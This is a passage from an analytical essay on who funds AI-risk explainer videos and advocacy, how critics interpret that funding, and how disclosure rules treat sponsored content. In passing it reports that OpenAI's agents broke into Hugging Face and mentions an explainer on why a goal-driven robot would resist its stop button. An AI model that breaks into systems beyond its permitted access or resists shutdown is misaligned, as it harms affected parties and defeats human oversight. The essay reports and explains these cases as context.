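5. The result serves the donors' interests.

If the first four premises are true, a small group of people is misleading the public without the public's knowledge. The fifth adds a selfish motive, but critics don't need it, because a funder's good intentions don't make a film any less misleading.

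### Who makes the accusation

The best-known version is David Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on tech culture researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt concluded that they are a "top down" movement, not a grassroots one, as Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025).

Trump officials took up the theme in September 2026. Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) quotes a Pentagon post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". The same month, Shyam Sankar's *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026) compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims a special right to decide everyone's future. Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software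 to the military.

Critics on the left mostly blame AI companies. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that stories about rogue AI attract media coverage and impress investors, and that the companies are the greater threat. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

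Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, says money on both sides has polarised the field. She said in the Post article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

The last group of critics takes the danger seriously but thinks the people warning about it are too close to the AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants "humanists" to take the lead instead.

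These critics could all be right about where the money comes from, but they make conflicting claims about whom it helps. Sacks thinks donors are using fear to hold the companies back, Marx thinks the companies are using it to get ahead, and Williams thinks the movement is too entangled with the companies to hold them back.

### A few donors and some very large totals

Weiss-Blatt traced much of the money to Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. In 2025 she put total funding for work on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. By October 2026 the total was about $2.9 billion, but that includes projected giving as well as grants already made.

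The Bull Moose Project has published much higher numbers, including a total of $5.9 billion for a network with Coefficient Giving at its centre. According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the group shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees. Its opponents could fairly ask about those ties, but a bigger problem is that the total probably includes a lot of money for work such as fighting malaria. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $4 billion in its history, mostly to causes unrelated to AI. The Bull Moose Project's own figure for candidates, undisclosed-donor political groups and AI safety organisations is $611 million, about a tenth of the total.

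Political spending is easier to count. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections by mid-October.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion | Weiss-Blatt, 2025 | Work to study or reduce existential risk from AI |
| About $2.9 billion | Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | Past grants and projected giving |
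| $5.9 billion, with $37.8 billion more pledged | Bull Moose Project | A network of donors around Coefficient Giving |
| $48 million | Analysis shared with Axios | AI safety spending on the 2026 elections |
| About $13 million | Grant and contract records | Payments to Robert Miles, Rational Animations, Kurzgesagt and Should We Studio |

We can learn almost nothing about funding for explainers from the largest totals, because they mostly cover research, training and policy work. The $13 million for the four video makers, much of which paid for films about other subjects, is less than half of one percent of Weiss-Blatt's latest total. If the true figure were five times as high, it would still be only a little over 2 percent.

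But the premise is about concentration, and it describes the funding of explainers well. Open Philanthropy supplied about 63 percent of Rational Animations' grants, and every grant to Miles on record came from the Long-Term Future Fund. Jacob Davis also complains in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that effective altruists increasingly give to one another. The article points to Manifund, a funder of AI safety videos that recently hired Caroline Ellison. Ellison was convicted of fraud in the collapse of FTX, whose charitable fund had given Rational Animations $400,000.

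Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. The donors' goals, at least, do differ. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI, while Open Philanthropy has paid for safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic. ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence.

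People in the donors' circle agree much more about the danger. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers attending a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is five times the median estimate AI researchers gave in 2023. The attendees weren't a sample of donors, but donors probably take much of their advice from people like them. The first premise is therefore broadly true for channels devoted to AI risk.

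### From hearing to believing

ControlAI's viewing figures are good evidence that money changes what people hear. The SciShow episode it sponsored drew 1.8 million views, about 225 times the combined views of everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026. Hardly any of those viewers would have looked for ControlAI themselves.

Sacks makes the stronger claim that donors have changed what Americans believe. His evidence is a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's grants, including press freedom. Sacks would at least need to show that American opinion changed as the donors' message spread, or that it changed more among people who had heard it.

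An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI could do enormous good but also poses unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. The spokesperson added that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. This rebuts the idea that Open Philanthropy is against technology, but it doesn't address how much influence one funder should have.

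Adelstein's reply was more relevant. He said that most people who fear AI worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which aren't the dangers the billionaires talk about. The Seismic Foundation's finding that the public ranked existential risk last supports him. If donors had spent a billion dollars on making Americans fear extinction, that ranking would suggest the spending hadn't worked very well.

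Fear of extinction has since become common. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. People can believe that and still worry more about their jobs, so the two findings are compatible. But by the time of the poll, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's post had spread across X, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had issued warnings of their own. Forlini adds that hostility to AI seems to have grown after the administration began attacking effective altruism. All of this makes it hard to say how much the explainers contributed.

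A large audience for a trailer doesn't guarantee one for the film. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superintelligence, had 5.8 million YouTube views. By a rough estimate from its box office, the film sold about 64,000 tickets in the United States.

The second premise is true of explainers if it means only that people hear a message they would otherwise have missed. It is unknown whether the message changes many minds.

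### False, or merely distracting

The scripts of the best-known films give the third premise some support, because the narrators usually hedge but leave out the best reason to disagree. Many critics on the left object instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, and they would still object if every sentence were carefully qualified.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to answer evidence against their product by calling for more research. AI companies, Kayser-Bril argues, instead flood the debate with dangers that haven't happened yet. The analogy is imperfect because no cigarette company tried to protect its sales by warning that its future products could be catastrophic.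 Still, legislators who spend time on superintelligence have less time for existing problems, such as hiring software that rejects qualified people.

Kayser-Bril's employer, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, is more moderate. It accepts that powerful AI may pose long-term risks but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention. This position is easier to defend than the claim that the risk is imaginary, because it requires only that other problems deserve more attention than they get.

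Researchers can test whether one worry crowds out another. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

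That is good evidence against crowding out among ordinary readers. It is much weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited, and Hickok's complaint was about policymakers. It also doesn't cover 40-minute films. Some funded creators, such as the Frame fellow Janet Oganah, mainly discuss present harms, and the Future of Life Institute has recruited labour unions to a declaration that includes accountability for AI companies.

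The third premise is therefore partly true of the films that argue AI could cause human extinction, because of what they omit. If the premise means that these films distract the public from everything else, it lacks support.

### Hank Green and ControlAI

The most detailed complaint about a single explainer concerns *We've Lost Control of AI*, a SciShow episode that ControlAI paid for. Hank Green had already published an hour-long, unsponsored interview on his personal channel with Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the SciShow episode, Green warned of catastrophe, drew on material from Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI, and recommended ControlAI to viewers who wanted to act. The episode's description also encouraged viewers to use ControlAI's tools for contacting politicians.

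The main objection in fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) is that ControlAI both funded the video and was the remedy it recommended. The critic writes, "The video itself is the advertisement." By contrast, when a technology reviewer breaks off from discussing iPads to sell a screen protector, viewers can tell the review from the advertisement.

This is right whether or not AI is dangerous. Suppose a company that sells water filters paid for a documentary on lead in drinking water, and the presenter ended by recommending its filters. Even if the lead was real and the filters were excellent, viewers would want to know whether the presenter had compared them with other filters or considered replacing the pipes. SciShow's viewers heard about the organisation that was paying, but people worried about AI have many organisations to choose from, with very different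 aims.

The critic also noticed that Green read out the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement almost word for word but dropped "extinction", so viewers heard only of a risk from AI. The critic suspects that the aim was to worry viewers enough that they would click through to ControlAI, but not so much that they would ask questions. ControlAI's page used "extinction" in its first sentence. Green may instead have been willing to vouch for a serious risk but not for extinction, which he doubts. Either way, viewers couldn't judge the statement properly without its most important word.

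The critic is wrong about who signed the statement and about which document came first. Green had said that Nobel Prize winners signed the statement, and the critic replies that they signed a different document, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed the 2023 statement and won Nobel Prizes in 2024. The critic also calls the red lines document the "original" from which the statement omits details, but it came out in September 2025, more than two years after the statement.

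The critic is right that company leaders signed the statement, as TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* also notes. The critic is also right that the statement doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction, how soon, or what anyone should do about it. People with very different views can sign a sentence that vague, so a long list of signatures shows less agreement than it seems to.

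Carl Brown, who makes the programming channel Internet of Bugs, goes further. After ControlAI approached him about working together, he looked into the group and came to feel that it was acting like a propaganda arm of the AI industry. The critic on fromjason.xyz agrees, but admits that ControlAI's opaque funding makes it difficult to know who the group speaks for. The complaint about funding is fair, but ControlAI's main demand is that governments prohibit what the largest AI companies are trying to build, and it would be strange for those companies to fund that.

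Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, told the Post that there is a "massive awareness gap" and that people now get much of their information from creators. That explains why ControlAI pays creators, but not why those creators should recommend ControlAI.

Green replied that he offers viewers a variety of views and himself leans towards finding talk of extinction "silly". His other work supports this. According to a summary of his video *Hank Green on AI's Real Danger, Who Controls How We See Reality*, his main worry is the power a few companies have over how billions of people understand the world. The second half features Cal Newport, a computer scientist who has accused AI companies of "doom trolling".

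So it isn't fair to call Green a mouthpiece for ControlAI. The rest of his channel disproves the accusation that he only promotes fear. But the objection to the remedy still holds, because interviewing Newport in another video doesn't give the first video's viewers a second organisation to consider.

### What the audience knows

The fourth premise is weaker for SciShow than for most funded channels, because the critic on fromjason.xyz could name the episode's funder without investigating. Someone who watches a grant-funded film may have to search a foundation's database, and even that may not be enough, as Marcus Abramovitch's incomplete total for Rational Animations showed.

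Viewers can also know a sponsor's name without knowing who funds the sponsor. Those who learn that ControlAI paid for an episode probably won't know who funds ControlAI, and few who see Open Philanthropy's name on a film will know that Moskovitz invested in an AI company.

The critics' own funding can also go unmentioned. When the New York Post reported the Bull Moose Project's totals, it quoted Nathan Leamer of Build American AI attacking "AI doomerism". Pixel Envy points out that the article didn't say who funds Leamer's group, which belongs to a political operation backed by AI investors and executives.

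### Donors with money in AI companies

Critics are right that some donors have financial ties to AI companies. Most of these ties are to Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI and promised to take safety more seriously. The table draws on the Post's reporting, Salon (2024), Fortune (2025) and Fortune (2026).

| Donor or funder | Connection to an AI company |
|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving | Early investor in Anthropic |
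| Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Put in $25 million and led Anthropic's first $124 million funding round |
| FTX, whose charitable fund supported Rational Animations | Invested $500 million in Anthropic. The stake later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy | On OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Later joined Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife |
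| Anthropic's seven co-founders | Have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth |

An early investment doesn't show what someone owns today. Moskovitz's foundation declined to comment to the Post on the subject, and Tallinn didn't respond.

The connection could soon matter much more. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic went public in November and expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). That money belongs to the company, but the listing also makes it easier for founders and employees to sell their own shares and give the proceeds away. Émile Torres had warned in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate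 Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that this would send billions of dollars to effective altruism, which Torres considers a dangerous cult.

Most of the explainers on record were made too early to have been funded by that wealth. Open Philanthropy's largest payments to video makers date from 2021 to 2024. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains that Open Philanthropy's money came mostly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. If a channel opens in 2027, most of its potential donors could hold shares in the same company.

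A promise to give the money away doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A donor who plans to spend every dollar of profit on good causes isn't motivated by personal greed, but would still want the profit to be larger.

### Who gains from fear

Having a stake in AI is different from gaining by frightening people about it. Critics suggest two ways an AI company could gain from fear. Fear could lead to regulation that only large companies can afford to follow, or it could make the product seem so powerful that investors want a share.

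The first premise is plausible for some rules, because large firms have compliance departments, while a start-up or a volunteer releasing a model for free may not. TheWrap's article quotes the investor Garry Tan, who thinks "doomers" could be helping big tech companies without meaning to. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

But much of the industry acts as if fear of AI hurts it. Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes strict regulation, raised $125 million in 2025, well over twice what Curi found safety donors had spent on the elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among its donors, but he dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. If fear were good for AI companies in general, their executives and investors wouldn't need to spend so much fighting the people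 who spread it.

The policy a film promotes also matters. A licensing rule might help Anthropic against a small competitor. ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic from building what its investors hope to profit from. A donor with Anthropic shares who paid for films promoting such a ban would be acting against their financial interest, unless they were sure no government would adopt it.

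The idea that fear works as advertising is harder to test. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* notes that executives at all three leading companies have said AI could cause human extinction. It is reasonable to wonder why they keep selling the technology. If the warnings were meant to impress investors, one would expect to find them in Anthropic's prospectus. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found only brief mentions of existential risk there, and thought the company was playing down the danger "quite a lot". This suggests that Anthropic doesn't think talk of extinction helps sell shares, but it isn't conclusive, since a company could use dramatic warnings in interviews and more restrained language in a legal filing.

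The worry also predates the companies. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that calling it a corporate stunt is "demonstrably false" because researchers had raised it decades before. He accepted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. The companies could still be making use of the argument even though they didn't invent it.

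Newport argues in *Dear AI Companies* that if the companies believe their warnings, they should do everything they can to stop the work, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money. Salon's writer raises much the same question about Tallinn, who warned of extinction while funding one of the companies in the race. Krueger describes a third possibility, that the executives are scared and want someone to end the race but don't believe anyone can. An executive who thinks that might conclude that building AI carefully is better than leaving it to a careless rival. This position is coherent, but it is also very convenient for people who stand to become rich from it.

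The ties could just as easily make explainers too gentle on AI companies. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, the editor Josh Marshall observes that the same circle of rationalists and effective altruists is prominent among both the people building AI and those warning about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who led *AI 2027*, told the Post that safety advocates aren't raising the alarm to help the companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many are too close to them and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

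Marx's version of the argument and Kokotajlo's lead to different predictions about what funded videos will say. If donors profit from alarm, funded explainers should exaggerate the danger. If donors want to protect Anthropic, the explainers should criticise OpenAI more harshly, treat Anthropic as the responsible alternative, and prefer modest rules to a ban. A researcher could check this by comparing how a large set of funded and unfunded videos treat each company. The video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI doesn't fit the second pattern, because it asks viewers to join a campaign that would stop all the companies, including Anthropic.

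The fifth premise is the weakest when applied to the explainers made so far. Donors with shares in Anthropic have a conflict of interest, but there is little sign that these films made them richer. The objection could become much stronger as Anthropic's founders and staff begin to give their money away.

### The genetic fallacy and the selected sample

Even if all five premises were true, they wouldn't show that AI is safe. Concluding that AI can't be dangerous because Moskovitz paid for the film would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Adelstein made the same point when he told Roytburg that some wealthy people's belief in a serious risk "isn't an argument against it".

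But viewers can reasonably give less weight to a film when they learn how its funder chose it. Suppose you think a claim about AI is as likely to be true as false, and an independent expert is about to study it. If the claim is true, the expert has an 80 percent chance of endorsing it. If it is false, the expert has a 30 percent chance of endorsing it by mistake. You then hear an endorsement. The probability that the claim is true rises from 50 percent to

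0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73 percent

Now suppose a funder interviews many experts and pays only for films by those who endorse the claim. You would hear an endorsement whether the claim was true or false, so hearing one tells you nothing, and you should stay at 50 percent. If you think there is an even chance that the funder selected the expert in this way, the endorsement is worth something in between. You would hear it 90 percent of the time if the claim were true and 65 percent of the time if it were false, which gives

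0.9 / (0.9 + 0.65) = 58 percent

In this example, selection can remove the reason to go above 50 percent, but it isn't a reason to go below it. Someone who drops to 20 percent on learning about the funder has committed the genetic fallacy. The exception is when a rich funder has searched everywhere for good arguments and the film still contains only bad ones, which is some evidence that good ones don't exist.

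A video's funding is a reason to discount only the claims that viewers have to take on trust. If a narrator reports that leading scientists are worried, for example, it matters a great deal who chose the scientists. But viewers can follow for themselves each step of Miles's explanation of why a robot with a fixed goal would resist its stop button, and university funding would not make that explanation any better.

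The same standard should apply to critics. Sankar works for Palantir, which sells AI to the Pentagon, and one of its co-founders has given money to Leading the Future. Those ties are a good reason to check his facts before repeating them, but they don't justify dismissing what he calls "overlapping institutions and fortunes", because the investments and the grants are real.

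## Disclosure: what is required, what is done, and whether it works

Viewers can take a funder's choice of film into account only if they know there was a funder. Disclosure means telling them who paid and on what terms. Almost everyone in the AI debate favours disclosure, at least by their opponents, but they agree much less about where the information should appear and how much viewers need.

### Four places to name a funder

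A creator or funder can disclose a payment at four levels:

1. The funder publishes it, for example in a grants database.
2. The producer lists its funders on its own website.
3. The video's description names them.
4. Someone says so aloud in the video.

Grants databases are the best source for researchers because they usually give dates and amounts, but hardly any viewers will open one. A spoken disclosure reaches nearly everyone watching at that moment. It is also the most likely to remain when someone reposts a clip of the film without the description.

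A disclosure's content matters as much as its placement. A useful one covers who paid, how much, for what, and who could change the script. A presenter could do this in about ten seconds: "A foundation that campaigns on AI gave us $200,000 for this year's videos, about half our budget. It chose the subject but didn't see the script." "Thanks to our friends at the foundation for their support" is shorter, but it could describe anything from a small gift to a co-written script.

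Disclosing the share of a channel's budget that a funder provides is probably more useful than disclosing the amount. Most viewers don't know whether $200,000 is a lot for an animation studio, but they can see that a channel would struggle to replace half its income.

### American advertising rules

The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how American law against deceptive advertising applies to people who recommend things for money. They aren't law, but the commission can take action against advertisers and creators whose conduct conflicts with the guides. Endorsers should disclose any connection to the seller that a significant minority of the audience wouldn't expect and that would affect how people judge the recommendation.

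The Federal Trade Commission requires a disclosure to be hard to miss and, on social media, unavoidable. If a video makes its recommendation in both sound and pictures, the disclosure should appear in both. In answers to common questions, the commission's staff say that naming the sponsor in a YouTube description isn't enough, because many people never read it. Thanking a company isn't enough either, since the speaker might only be grateful for a good product. Creators don't have to give the amount, and can say "paid" whether they received $100 or $1,000.

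The film that Rational Animations made with ControlAI would do moderately well by this standard. The narrator thanks ControlAI and says its support is why viewers can watch the film, which is clearer than a bare thank-you. But the narrator never says "paid", and the thanks come after the whole argument, when some viewers have left.

The staff also reject some excuses that any funded creator might offer. In one example, a YouTuber who reviews knives receives free ones from manufacturers, has no duty to review them, and feels that the gifts make no difference. The staff advise disclosing the gifts anyway, because what matters is whether viewers would judge the review differently if they knew. They also note that someone who keeps receiving gifts may hope for more, and that a paid reviewer who mentions a product's faults must still disclose the payment. By the same reasoning, a creator who worried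 about AI long before receiving a grant would still have something to disclose.

However, the guides apply only to advertising by or for a marketer, and the commission has no jurisdiction over political advertisements. A foundation that pays for an explanation of AI risk usually isn't selling anything.

The guides define "product" broadly enough to include a company or a whole industry. If an AI company paid a creator to praise the AI industry, the video could therefore count as an endorsement, whereas a film warning people about the industry promotes no product. The rule seems stricter for the industry's side, but a company can avoid much of it by paying for videos about policy. For example, a video claiming that "safety rules will make us lose to China" is a political argument rather than an advertisement, even if the company would profit from it just as it would from a video praising its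 chatbot.

American law applies to creators living abroad if American viewers will foreseeably see their videos. The staff's example is a video blogger in London who promotes products also sold in America.

### American election rules

The Federal Election Commission requires "paid for by" notices on many political advertisements. Its *Technological Modernization* rule (2024), in force since 1 March 2024, extended this requirement to some paid online messages but not to most paid influencers.

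The gap comes from the phrase "promoted for a fee". Covington's *Despite Political Divide, FEC Found Common Ground in '24* (2025) explains that the commission counts only payments to a website or platform to promote content. A post therefore needs a notice if a campaign pays Instagram to show it to more people, but not if the campaign pays only the influencer who wrote it.

A Republican commissioner called this a win for free speech, according to Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023). Two Democratic commissioners objected that influencers must disclose being paid to endorse toothpaste but not being paid to endorse a candidate, as quoted in *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole* (Weber, 2026).

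Secrecy can be a condition of payment. According to a 2025 WIRED report cited by Weber, Chorus, a group aligned with the Democrats, offered influencers $8,000 a month under contracts that barred them from disclosing the arrangement. Political committees must report what they spend on influencers, but they don't have to name those they pay through an agency. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reports a test in which 35 percent of TikTok influencers agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing the payment.

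Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) asked the Federal Election Commission to require notices on political content that influencers are paid to create or promote. Representative Mark Takano's *PAID Act*, drafted in June 2026, would require them on certain messages that political committees pay for, starting in 2027. Neither would help much soon, because the commission needs four members to act. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026) reported that by October the commission had two members and couldn't enforce even its existing rules.

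Most AI explainers would probably fall outside stricter election rules too. Before the commission voted, the law firm alert *FEC Looks to End Year With Significant Changes to Regulations* noted that the online rules for individuals and organisations concern "express advocacy", roughly a direct call to elect or defeat a candidate. A filmmaker can tell viewers that superintelligence would kill them, or that fearing it is foolish, without mentioning a candidate.

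### Europe, Britain and YouTube

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025, reaches further because it covers messages about legislation as well as elections. A message, normally a paid one, can count as political advertising if it is both designed and likely to influence a vote or a legislative or regulatory process. The advertisement must carry a label naming the sponsor and, where relevant, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. A longer notice must give details such as the amount spent. The regulation applies to messages aimed at people in the EU even if the publisher is elsewhere.

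Ordinary editorial work doesn't count unless a third party pays specifically for it, so a general grant to a channel would rarely trigger the rule. Payment for a film urging Europeans to support a particular AI law could trigger it. ControlAI's appeal is a borderline case because it is part of a campaign for legislation, but an invitation to join a movement may be too loosely connected to any actual legislative process.

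In November 2024, Google announced that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU because it found the regulation too hard to apply. It said YouTube would also not allow paid political promotions covered by the regulation there, so a rule meant to tell viewers who paid for a video could keep them from seeing it.

Whether Britain's advertising code requires disclosure depends partly on who controlled the content, which is the most important question for explainers. The Advertising Standards Authority treats a creator's post as an advertisement if a brand paid for it and had some control over it, for example by requiring certain messages or approving the final version. The creator must then make clear that it is advertising. If the brand paid but had no control, the code generally doesn't apply, though consumer law may still require disclosure when the post promotes a product.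 The code also exempts messages whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum.

YouTube itself requires creators to tick a box if a video contains paid promotion, and viewers then see a short notice at the start. YouTube's definition of sponsorship includes videos that a third party has financed in whole or in part, which is broad enough to cover many production contracts. But the notice says only that the video "includes paid promotion" and doesn't name the sponsor. Revision Legal's *YouTubers* warns that the notice alone doesn't satisfy the Federal Trade Commission's standard.

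The table applies each rule to three kinds of payment that a foundation or campaign group might make for a film about AI risk.

| Rule | Unrestricted grant | Production contract | Sponsored video |
|---|---|---|---|
| US endorsement guides | No | No, unless the film promotes a product for a marketer | Same as for a contract |
| US election rules | No | No, unless someone also pays a platform to spread a message for or against a candidate | Same as for a contract |
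| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Rarely | Only if the film aims to influence a vote, law or regulation in the EU | Same as for a contract |
| UK advertising code | No | Possibly, if the film is promotional and the funder controls it | Possibly, on the same conditions |
| YouTube's label | Probably not | Probably | Yes |

Nearly all disclosure rules exempt unrestricted grants. Lawmakers would have trouble ending that exemption sensibly, because a rule that covered every grant would also apply to museums and to physicists who post lectures online. The exemption matters a great deal for AI explainers, though, since a channel can depend on a grant far more than on any one sponsor. Few of the grants to these channels were completely unrestricted, but under most of the rules, a grant that only specified the subject wouldn't make the films advertising.

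### What journalists ask of their donors

American public television has dealt with the problem for decades by naming its funders on air. *Everybody Who Isn’t “Viewers Like You”* (4gravitons, 2026), a physicist's blog post, describes the lists of foundations, companies and government agencies that came before children's programmes. These funders all wanted to change what children knew, and few parents minded. The physicist thinks such funding is fine for "truth-tellers", who teach what is already known, but not for "truth-seekers", such as journalists, whose audience wants their independent judgement. On YouTube it can be hard to tell which kind of person is talking.

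The distinction between education and advocacy is useful, although one video can contain both. Robert Miles's stop-button tutorial is education. Viewers have more reason to ask who paid for a video when its narrator says that extinction is the default path, because that is a judgement on a disputed question.

Besides naming funders, PBS, the American public broadcaster, considers whether a funder controlled the content and whether the public might reasonably think it did. Under the second criterion, the perception test, PBS can reject money from a funder with a clear and direct interest in the programme's subject, even if the funder never interfered.

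The test's best-known case is *The Pension Peril*, a series about the cost of public employees' retirement benefits. WNET, a public station in New York, began the series in 2013 with $3.5 million from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. John Arnold, a former energy trader, had also put money into political efforts to cut those benefits. The journalist David Sirota drew attention to the connection in February 2014, and within days WNET said it would return the money and suspend the series. The test did not require proof that the foundation had influenced the content.

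Most of the funded films about AI risk would have trouble passing the same test. Open Philanthropy wanted more people to work on catastrophic risks and paid for films about one of them. The connection with ControlAI is even more direct. A film about why AI needs little regulation would also fail if an AI company paid for it.

Applied strictly, the test would rule out most funders of films about AI, because few people would spend $3 million explaining a subject in which they had no interest. An animation channel that gave up a grant might have to close, whereas PBS could stay on the air. A milder rule would use the test to decide how prominent the disclosure should be. If viewers might reasonably suspect that the funder shaped the film, the narrator should name the funder aloud and explain what it was allowed to do.

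Nonprofit newsrooms take money from donors with a stake in the coverage but try to keep them out of the reporting. Proof News accepts donations for coverage of particular subjects, gives donors no right to review it, and names everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year. The Center for Sustainable Journalism's *Supporters* lists donors starting at the same threshold. The law doesn't require nonprofits to name individual donors, as Columbia Journalism Review noted in its July 2026 report on Restoration News, a politically funded conservative outlet.

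Some journalists restrict funders more than any of the advertising rules do. GIJN, an international network of investigative reporters, advises in *Strategies To Seek Funding For Investigative Journalism* that donors shouldn't even see a draft before publication. ControlAI's role in the Rational Animations script would never be acceptable in a newspaper investigation, but such a role is normal in a joint production, provided viewers know the production is joint.

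The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporting on AI, is the closest comparison in subject matter. Articles it supports end with a note about the grant. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calls the programme an "AI fear factory". By its calculation, Tarbell pays an average of more than $7,600 an article, and some grants reach $20,000. Tarbell replies to such criticism that donors have no say, a panel of judges scores the applications, and its staff don't see stories before publication.

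Dossier makes two good points. Most readers have never heard of Tarbell, so its name doesn't tell them that a significant part of its money comes from Open Philanthropy. Choosing which proposals to fund also creates a selection effect, even if nobody at Tarbell edits the articles. But Dossier also claims that the grants buy apocalyptic coverage, and it doesn't support this with the necessary comparison between funded and unfunded articles. The note at the end of each article may be easy to miss, but it helps a suspicious reader start looking into the funding.

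### What the channels tell viewers

The table lists the disclosures on record for five channels. Rational Animations has two rows because its grant-funded films and its film with ControlAI differ so much. "Not confirmed" means that a disclosure may or may not exist.

| Channel or film | Funder publishes the payment | Producer lists funders | Description names them | Said aloud | Amount, and control of the script |
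|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations, grant-funded films | Yes, for Open Philanthropy's grants | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Amounts public. Any say over scripts not confirmed |
| Rational Animations with ControlAI | Not confirmed | Named ControlAI when posting the script on LessWrong | Not confirmed | Yes, near the end | Amount not disclosed. Co-writing and feedback disclosed on LessWrong |
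| Robert Miles | Yes for the 2020 grant, with reasons | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Amount public. Any say over scripts not confirmed |
| Kurzgesagt | Yes for one contract | Yes, on its partnership page | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Amount public. Approval terms not disclosed |
| AI in Context | Not confirmed for the channel itself | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Film costs public, but not who covered them |
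| SciShow's ControlAI episode | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Points to ControlAI's tools. Naming it as funder not confirmed | Viewers could tell that ControlAI was the funder. Exact wording not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Grant amounts are often public, but they are published where viewers won't look. Viewers of the two ControlAI videos could learn the funder's name from the video itself, but not how much it paid. No channel in the table is known to have put all four pieces of information in one place.

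If a channel named its funders, viewers would also not have to rely on what the funders choose to publish. Open Philanthropy, for example, usually leaves out contracts.

Two of the channels have been more open than the law requires. Kurzgesagt has said that Open Philanthropy had no influence on its 2024 film about AI. Viewers can't check this without seeing the contract, but the claim is definite, and Kurzgesagt would be embarrassed if someone disproved it. The AI in Context team published detailed costs for its first two films. Other filmmakers can learn from these what such work requires, but the costs don't identify who funded the films.

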